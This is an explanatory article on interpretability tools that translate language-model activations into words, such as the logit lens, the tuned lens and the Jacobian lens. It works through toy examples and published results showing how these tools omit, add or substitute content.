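# How the tools that translate a model's internal states for people distort them

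## Activations, explanations and the translators between them

Interpretability is the part of AI research that examines the inside of a neural network to find out what it has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers can copy any of these lists but cannot read them, so they use a further component, called a translator, to turn the numbers into words, pictures or sounds. The translator's output for one list is called a readout, and the network under study is called the target model.

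Translators make mistakes, and a wrong readout usually looks just like a right one. Someone who reads "the model suspects a test" in a readout may take it for a fact about the target model when it came from the translator. All translators start from the target model's activations, but how often this error occurs and what can limit it depend on how each one works.

### One sentence through a transformer

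Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Week 1*, the opening notes of a Northeastern University course on interpretability, uses the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the" as an example. A model has to continue it, and a good continuation is "trumpet".

The model works on tokens rather than letters. A small program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are often words or parts of words. They come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, that the developers settled before training. Suppose each of the four words here is one token. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, so there are now four positions with one list of numbers at each.

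These lists then go through a stack of layers, 96 in the 2020 model GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. One, attention, moves information between positions. The model has to predict the next word from the position of "the", a word that has nothing to do with music, but attention can bring information there from "Miles", "Davis" and "plays". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as the place where a model often transforms features and retrieves facts, so an MLP might connect Miles Davis's name with the trumpet.

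Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each adds its result to the list that is already there. If h₀ is the embedding at some position, and a₁ and m₁ are what attention and the MLP contribute in layer 1, then

h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

and after layer L

h_L = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the information one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, for example the residual stream at "the" after layer 40. The list may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

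The content of an activation changes with depth. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than the token at that position, while at the last layer the model's prediction can be read from it directly. Activations in between carry a wide mix of information, from low-level details such as a word's part of speech or a line's length in characters to the people, places and kind of situation the text describes.

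The model turns its final activation into a prediction using the unembedding, a matrix with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each row entry by entry with the final activation and adds up the products to get that token's score. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a toy model's final activation is (2, 1, 0), the row for "trumpet" is (3, 1, 0) and the row for "piano" is (1, 1, 2). "Trumpet" then scores 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7 and "piano" scores 3. If the vocabulary held only these two tokens, the softmax would give "trumpet" a probability of about 98%.

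### Why the numbers need a translator

Researchers have what *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls "perfect access" to the activations of every artificial neuron, whereas neuroscientists have to work with partial and noisy recordings of a brain. The activations are still hard to interpret, because a single number in the residual stream has no fixed meaning.

The toy model shows why. Suppose we rotate the first two entries of everything by a quarter turn, so that (x, y, z) becomes (−y, x, z). The activation is now (−1, 2, 0), the row for "trumpet" is (−1, 3, 0) and the row for "piano" is (−1, 1, 2). The first entry of the activation has gone from 2 to −1, but the scores are still 7 and 3, so the model's behaviour has not changed. The same holds for a full transformer if we rotate all the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream (leaving aside some rescaling between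 layers). Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", so it makes no sense to ask what a single entry, such as number 512, stands for.

Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are patterns across many entries at once. A direction comes without a name, so a person or a tool has to supply one. There may be no good name, because a network can have a coherent, reusable concept for which people lack a word, as Barez and colleagues point out. A translator that has to answer in English will still produce some English for that concept.

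There are four main families of translator. Vocabulary lenses, such as the logit lens, apply the unembedding (sometimes after a correction) to an activation from a middle layer and return a ranked list of tokens. Labelled features come from methods that split an activation into a sum of a few learned directions. A person or a language model writes a short description of each direction after looking at the texts where it is strongest. Image and sound decoders turn an internal state into a picture or audio. The newest translators are language models that take in an activation and write about it. Some answer questions about the activation, while natural language autoencoders produce a description from which a partner model tries to rebuild it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these models "activation verbalisers".

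Each of these translators adds something of its own. A lens can output only words from a fixed list. A label depends on which example texts the labeller saw. A language model that writes descriptions has already learned a great deal about the world, and about how such descriptions usually read, before it is given any activations.

### Omission, addition and substitution

In *A description of various types of omissions, additions and errors of translation*, Barik (1994) sorted the ways human simultaneous interpreters depart from a speaker's words into omissions, additions and substitutions. The same three categories work for the distortions that tools introduce when they translate activations.

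Suppose the activation at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the" encodes exactly three facts: the sentence is about a jazz musician, the next word will name a brass instrument, and the sentence is in the present tense. Suppose also that a translator produces this readout: "A sentence about a jazz musician born in Illinois. The next word will name a string instrument."

| In the activation | In the readout | Result |
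|---|---|---|
| Jazz musician | Jazz musician | Correct |
| Present tense | (nothing) | Omission |
| Brass instrument | String instrument | Substitution |
| (nothing) | Born in Illinois | Addition |

An omission is content in the activation that is missing from the readout. An addition is content the translator put in the readout that is not in the activation. A substitution is content in the activation that the readout renders as something else. It is more useful to count the string instrument as one substitution than as an omission plus an addition, because the translator correctly identified an instrument but got the kind wrong.

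The birthplace is an addition, even though Miles Davis was born in Illinois. The activation (by stipulation) holds nothing about birthplaces, and the translator added it from its own general knowledge. Anyone who checks the readout against an encyclopedia will miss the error. Whether a statement is true of the activation is a separate question from whether it is true of the world or of the input text. A fluent, specific but false statement in a readout is usually called a confabulation, and it can arise by addition or by substitution.

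Omissions are harder to notice. A readout of a few dozen words can't cover everything in thousands of numbers, so it always leaves something out. Readers go wrong when they assume that a concept missing from the readout is also missing from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which concerns language models that answer questions about activations, uses the term "AO-verbalizability" for the translator's ability to turn information in an activation into the intended answer. A translator can lack that ability for a concept that is present in the activation.

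A bilingual listener can check a human interpreter by comparing the two versions, but nobody can compare an activation with its explanation this way. The table above has a left-hand column only because the example is made up. In a real case, researchers have to fill in that column by some other method, which also has errors.

### Present, used, explanatory

Suppose now that a better translator gets the instrument right, and the readout contains the words "brass instrument". Concluding that the model wrote "trumpet" because it represented a brass instrument requires separate evidence that the information is present in the activation, that the model uses it, and that it explains this particular output.

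For presence the usual check is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each one by hand or by construction (brass or not brass), and fits a simple classifier of the form

ŷ = g(W·h + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on texts that it did not see in training, the activations carry information that goes with the label. Strictly speaking, a probe is itself a translator, one with a vocabulary of two words. Its advantage is that the right answers are known in advance, so the researcher can count its errors.

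High accuracy can still mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a control by Hewitt and Liang, who give each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them, so the difference, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the first probe's accuracy is due to the activations.

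The probe is kept simple because a more powerful one could work out facts that the target model never did. An activation that identifies Miles Davis contains, in one sense, everything that follows from his identity, so a powerful enough decoder could work out from it what he played, where he was born and how many letters his name has. Some researchers have nonetheless argued for the most powerful probe available, saying that it gives the best estimate of the total information in the activation. I think the two sides are right about different questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three: whether the information is there at all, whether a linear classifier can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it.

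The distinction matters for translators because a language model is among the most powerful decoders and could work out the answer itself. A correct statement in its readout is therefore weak evidence that the target model had computed the same thing.

A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not whether the model uses it, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. An activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Some philosophers define representation partly by use. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, counts information as a representation only if the system uses it to perform its task.

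To test for use, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. The commonest way is steering. One takes the average activation over texts that call for a string instrument, subtracts the average over texts that call for a brass one, and gets a vector v that points from brass towards strings. While the model processes "Miles Davis plays the", one then replaces the activation h with

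h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. If "violin" becomes more likely and unrelated predictions stay put, the direction has an influence on the output. The reverse experiment removes the component of h along some direction and looks for damage. Here a null result proves little, since a model may keep copies of the same information elsewhere.

Even successful steering doesn't fully explain how the model produced its original output. The added vector may disturb several things at once, or affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, the model may have written "trumpet" because that word often follows the name Miles Davis, without using the concept "brass instrument" at all, and adding a strong enough vector for string instruments could still make it write "violin".

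Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out these steps using a model that refuses harmful requests as an example. If some activations correlate with refusal, a researcher may conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that it targets the mechanism of refusal. Explaining a particular output requires the counterfactual claim that a different internal state would have led to a different answer to the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

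In practice researchers settle for a specific prediction that could fail. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use as their benchmark a test in which a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The experimenters suppress the model's internal feature for Texas and replace it with the one for California. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer "Sacramento", and any other city would count against it. Šekrst and Geld consider this a good test because the researchers' prediction is checked against the model's own answer, which does not depend on their explanation. The test also takes a great deal of human work for each prompt, which is much of the appeal of a translator that produces a finished sentence at once.

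## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest translator for a language model is a part of the model itself, the unembedding. Researchers can apply it to an activation from the middle of the network as well as to the final one. nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens, after "logit", the name for a token's score before the softmax.

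The procedure has three steps. Take the activation h at some layer ℓ, apply the normalisation that the model normally applies only at the end (a standard rescaling of the list), and multiply by the unembedding W_U:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

After the softmax, the readout consists of the highest-ranked tokens. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It has 48 layers, so each position in a text yields 48 rankings, one per layer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes each ranking as the prediction the model would make if it had to make one at that layer. Later layers may still overwrite that prediction.

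The rankings made sense on GPT-2. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which contains the phrase "model with 175 billion". After "175", the top token was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in later layers. The earliest layers usually gave either nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and the predictions improved from there. The ranking often came close to the final one long before the last layer.

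A word's absence from the lens's output is harder to interpret. In another test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. It did so correctly, but at the last position the lens ranked the word first only in the last layers. Either the activation held "plasma" in a form that the lens could not read, or attention fetched the word from its earlier position only in those layers. nostalgebraist found that the word was still unusually prominent at that earlier position in later layers, which fits the second explanation.

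The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer, lose no information and compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and the lens would return nonsense. This is less likely because each layer adds to what is already there, which makes keeping the coordinates fixed easy to learn, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither guarantees that a given model keeps its coordinates fixed.

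### The same concept in rotated coordinates

In a toy model, activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding row for "trumpet" is (1, 0) and the row for "violin" is (0, 1), so the two entries of the final activation are the scores of the two words. After "Miles Davis plays the", the final activation is (3, 1).

Suppose the middle layer holds the same information after a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The activation there is (−1, 3). A later layer adds (4, −2), which brings it back to (3, 1), and the model writes "trumpet". Leaving out the normalisation, the lens gives:

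| Layer | Activation | "trumpet" | "violin" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | violin (98%) |
| Final | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | trumpet (88%) |

The lens substituted "violin" for what the middle layer represented, because it applied the final layer's coordinates to numbers that don't use them. Readers can't detect the error from the probability either, since the wrong word gets a higher probability in the middle layer than the right word gets in the final layer.

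Real models do change coordinates between layers, though less neatly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how activation entries vary together at each layer of the model Pythia 12B. These patterns were less similar the further apart two layers were, and the last layer's pattern often differed sharply from those of earlier layers.

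They also found models on which the logit lens failed. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a variant that first passes the activation through the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. nostalgebraist had concluded from GPT-2 that activations almost never look like the input, but starting with BLOOM would have led to the opposite conclusion.

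Even where the readouts looked sensible, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens (q) and once using the model's final output (p). They compared the two averages with the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits. That means the lens gave the tokens the model favours, on a weighted geometric average, 16 to 32 times too little probability. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

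### A correction for each layer

The model's real output depends on the activation plus everything the later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero. If they are not zero on average, the lens leaves out a constant that the model relies on, so Belrose and colleagues put a learned constant b_ℓ in its place. They dealt with the change of coordinates by adding a learned matrix A_ℓ. The result is the tuned lens:

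TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix A and then adds a constant shift b. Each layer gets its own map. In the toy model, the right A turns (x, y) into (y, −x), and b is zero. This map turns (−1, 3) into (3, 1), and the lens returns "trumpet".

Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, not the model itself, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at layer ℓ. The target is the model's prediction rather than the actual next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues point out that training therefore does not push the translator to learn anything the model has not learned. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

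On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, and with much less bias. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further. On one set of texts, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens made for Vicuna, and on a set of chat conversations the two did not differ significantly.

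A lens could match the model's output while relying on different information, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks. In the first, they found the directions in the activation that most affect the lens's output. They erased each direction in turn by replacing the activation's component along it with its average value, and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then made the same erasures inside the model and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and only a small one on the model. But some directions that barely affected the lens still affected the model, so the lens leaves out some information the model uses.

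In the second check, the researchers tested whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's when the activation is changed. At a layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the activation's components along the ten most important directions with those from another text, then compared the shift in the lens's probabilities with the shift in the model's. Agreement rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

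### Reading ahead

The tuned lens can also mislead, by showing an answer before the model has computed it. In the toy model, (−1, 3) has so far stood for "trumpet" in rotated coordinates. Suppose instead that the middle layer represents only the person the sentence is about, with Miles Davis as (−1, 3) and the violinist Itzhak Perlman as (−3, 1), and that a later layer looks up the instrument. The same matrix A turns the first vector into (3, 1) and the second into (1, 3), so the lens returns "trumpet" for Davis and "violin" for Perlman. Its training loss is as low as before, but it now shows an instrument at a layer that represents only the person.

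The causal checks would not catch this. Erasing the direction that separates Davis from Perlman would change the lens's output and the model's output in the same way, whether that direction encodes instruments or people. The checks show that the lens relies on information the model also uses, but not that the word in the readout describes that information correctly.

This matters most when a researcher wants to see the intermediate steps of a computation. In the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a lens could show "Austin" at a layer where the model has identified only Texas. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) attributes this to the training objective, which rewards recovering the model's eventual output. The Jacobian lens, a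 newer tool, avoids training a translator to recover that output.

The tuned lens does more than copy the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from an artificial random process, for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. Tuned-lens readouts from the middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens was trained only on the model's outputs, not on the correct probabilities, so the better prediction must have come from the activations. Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models worked examples with wrong answers. On three models, accuracy read from an earlier layer was well above chance, but it fell to chance by the last layer.

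The translator's own contribution is hardest to judge in the first layers. If an activation held nothing useful, the best lens would ignore it and use b to return the average of all the model's final predictions, which is the fixed answer with the lowest KL loss. Its top word would then be something like "the" for every text, and that word would come entirely from the translator.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found similar readouts in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. The logit lens showed mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues distrust the logit lens in those layers. They treat the tuned-lens result as a fact about the model, which they say starts with a statistical guess and then refines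 it.

They tested whether the common words came from the lens. In one test, the tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the final layer's. This is weak evidence, because training pushes even a lens that ignores the activation toward that match. In a better test, they cut the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, whereas a lens that only repeated averages should have ranked it lower. But the test covers a single word and doesn't show how much of the 75% comes from b.

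Gupta and colleagues also checked the tuned lens with an experiment that did not depend on it. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) reaching the top of the ranking by a certain layer, after which the model seemed to choose among them. The researchers took activations from a run in which the model was labelling reviews "positive" or "negative" and inserted them into a run on multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it at a late one. The layer where the behaviour switched agreed with the lens for GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not for Llama 3 8B, where near misses such as "neutral" and lower-case letters appeared among the permitted answers.

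A lens that predicts the output better may be a worse guide to where to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the two lenses as ways to choose a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B. The tuned lens did as well as the logit lens only on geography questions.

### A decoding method that worked on one family

Some researchers have built tools on what the logit lens showed in a few models. One is DoLa, a method meant to make a model's answers more factual. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so that a true answer gains probability there while a merely plausible one does not. At each step DoLa finds the earlier layer whose logit-lens distribution q_P differs most from the final distribution q_L. It then scores each reasonably likely token v by

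log(q_L(v) / q_P(v)),

which favours tokens that gained probability between the two layers.

The DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and searched for the best settings for each. They measured, among other things, the share of probability each model gave to correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised this share from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Pythia 6.9B. (The DoLa paper had reported 0.64 for Llama 7B, but its calculation left out a softmax.) Six other models changed by at most 0.01, and two got worse, with Qwen 2 72B falling from 0.63 to 0.46. On a second test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B gained five percentage points, Pythia lost three, and the rest changed by about a point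 at most.

To find the reason, Da Silva and colleagues plotted the logit lens's probabilities for correct and incorrect answers layer by layer. Both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their explanation is that knowledge does not build up gradually in the way DoLa assumes.

That may be right, but the plots are themselves logit-lens readouts. If a model represents its early answers in other coordinates, the lens would show low probabilities until the coordinates line up, and then the probabilities of all the answers would jump at once. The experiment shows that a pattern found with the lens in one family of models can be absent in another, but it can't establish whether the models retrieve facts differently or the lens just works better on some of them.

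### Effects that pass through later layers

A lens also shows only which next words an activation favors. An activation can influence the output without favoring any particular next words, for example by changing what a later layer does.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for cases of this. He steered six models by adding the difference between their average activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. When the task was to name a country's capital, adding this vector at layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B gave 88% correct answers. Without steering, the logit lens placed the correct capital among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of the countries at any layer. Steering barely raised that figure.

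The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Nadaf counted steering as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens had to show it as the next token. He also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only one of 14 such gaps, and concluded that differences in coordinates did not explain them. But his version could only stretch and shift each entry separately, so it could not have undone even the quarter turn in the toy model. His most informative test used a small neural network as a probe, with a random-label control like Hewitt and Liang's. The probe recovered the answer in five of ten cases, including the capitals, so in those five the activations contained information that the lens missed.

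Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, worked out what a direct projection ignores. They studied sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions that add up to an activation. When a feature adds a vector v to the residual stream, part of its influence goes straight to the unembedding. This is the direct effect. Later layers also read v and add something in response, which is the indirect effect. For small changes, a matrix J_k describes how layer k responds, so that v becomes v + J_k v after that layer. With two layers left, the total effect on the scores is

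W_U (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v = W_U (v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v),

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the other three. In the toy model, a feature that adds (0, 1) seems to promote "violin". If a later layer responds by adding (3, −1), the total is (3, 0), and the feature actually promotes "trumpet".

Query Lens keeps all the terms. To test it, Lee and colleagues switched on one feature at a time while a model continued 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. They then counted how many of these appeared in each method's list of 25 tokens for the feature.

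| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens performed best on every model, but for the last two its confidence intervals overlap with the logit lens's. Its advantage grew with the number of layers between the feature and the output, as expected if the logit lens misses indirect effects. The tuned lens did not help here. Lee and colleagues think this is because its map was trained on whole activations, which combine many features, and does not carry over to a single feature.

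The scores are low for every method. Even on GPT-2 Small, Query Lens found only about four of the 25 tokens that a feature promotes. It did much better at finding the input words that activate a feature, using a second version that follows the effects backwards through the earlier layers. On GPT-2 Small, this version listed 39% of the words that activated a feature most strongly, compared with 8% for the equivalent direct projection.

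## The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes to a middle-layer activation affect the model's final activations, and used the average of these measurements to translate middle-layer activations into final ones. The tuned lens instead trains a map to match the model's output.

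A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The number in row i and column j tells how fast entry i of the final activation changes as entry j of the middle-layer activation increases. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final activation at t and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues computed these slopes on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's ordinary training data, and averaged them over prompts and positions:

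J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one matrix per layer. The lens applies it to an activation and then proceeds like the logit lens:

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. If the later layers always undo a quarter turn, as in the toy model with "trumpet" and "violin", J_ℓ undoes that turn too, and the lens returns the right word.

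A high rank means that, on average across many contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to say that token, now or later. The model may never say it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The activation also may not have this effect in the text at hand, because the slopes come from other texts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across contexts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general link to a word with how that prompt uses the concept.

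### A fitted line and a slight push

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, explains why averaged slopes can work better than a fitted map. Its example is the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When a model reads "Jordan", it looks up facts about him, including basketball, before it reaches the words that determine which of them it will need.

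Suppose a middle-layer activation has one entry for "Jordan" and one for "basketball", and the final layer uses the same two entries as scores. A later layer does the lookup by adding 3 to the basketball entry whenever the Jordan entry is above 1.

| Text | Middle layer (Jordan, basketball) | Final layer (Jordan, basketball) |
|---|---|---|
| About Jordan | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| About basketball, without Jordan | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
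| About neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Linear regression finds the linear map that best predicts the final layer from the middle one. Here the prediction is perfect, because the final basketball score is exactly 1.5 times the Jordan entry plus the basketball entry. For the middle-layer state (2, 0), a lens built on this map ranks "basketball" first with a score of 3, ahead of "Jordan" with 2. But the middle layer contains nothing about basketball yet, so the lens has added it.

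Raising the Jordan entry slightly, from 2 to 2.01, changes only the final Jordan score, because the lookup has already switched on and adds the same 3 as before. In the other two texts, an increase from 0 to 0.01 is too small to switch the lookup on. The slope from "Jordan" to "basketball" is therefore zero in all three texts, J_ℓ is the identity, and the lens correctly reads (2, 0) as "Jordan".

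Regression would make the same mistake even if the model did no lookup. Texts about Jordan often contain words such as "court", and attention could bring "basketball" from those words into the final activation. Regression would attribute this to the Jordan entry because the two occur together. Slightly changing the Jordan entry does not change the other words in the text, so the Jacobian does not attribute "basketball" to that entry.

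The example works because no activation is close to the threshold of 1. If many were, a slight push would sometimes switch the lookup on, and the average slope would no longer be zero. In the extreme case where the activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the output depends only on them, the average slope equals the regression slope by Stein's lemma, so the J-lens would read ahead just as a fitted lens does. Real activations are not Gaussian, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines how this affects the match between the averaged Jacobian and the best possible readout. Only experiments can show how much the J-lens reads ahead on a real model.

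### Finding unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming verse and typos. In each, the model had to work out a known concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens recovered the concept at k if the word was among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into a single score, which is 1 if a lens always ranked the concept first.

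The J-lens scored highest on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and verse. In those two tasks, the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept.

One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (layers are numbered as percentages of the network's depth) it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

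The same comparison helps explain why the tuned lens produces common words in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens because of its learned constant b. When the researchers removed b, the two lenses' readouts became almost identical.

Independent tests also favour the J-lens, but the size of its advantage varies. *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for correct answers that the model held back, counting an answer as found if it ranked in the top ten. The J-lens found 25 in the middle layers and the logit lens 21. In the four extra cases, the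 J-lens ranked the answer eighth or ninth and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, so the difference depends on the cutoff.

The score used by Gurnee and colleagues measures whether the right word appears, but not how many wrong words appear with it.

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens also corrects for coordinates and counts effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version that counts only the effect on the current position. According to the review, this version did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. That fits the Jordan example, since "basketball" is more likely to appear later in the sentence than directly after "Jordan". Correcting the coordinates may still matter more than the score suggests. Gurnee and colleagues say that the restricted version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers,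 and a score that accepts a hit at any layer would mostly not reflect this.

### Swapping one concept for another

A lens may find a word without finding the direction that the model computes with. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model at every position in the prompt. Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of W_U J_ℓ. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction. The swap changes this to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

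For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping made the new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

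These swaps might instead have worked because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8", so the swap inserted part of the new answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

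They also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, they built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a part made from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the answer changed in only 6% of cases.

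Swaps often fail, however. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another on prompts about its different properties, such as a country's capital or language. This produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its direction for "three" may differ from the one the lens assigns to that word.

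### Most of the activation lies outside the readout

There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so one could build almost any activation from enough J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time, usually up to 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. At the layers they measured, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this is not a percentage of the model's dimensions or a measure of how much information the lens captures. Still, most of the variation between activations is outside the part the lens describes.

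One experiment directly shows the lens omitting information that the model used. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue a passage, it used the line length to break its lines at about the right place, but practically no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked it for the line length of one passage, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions.

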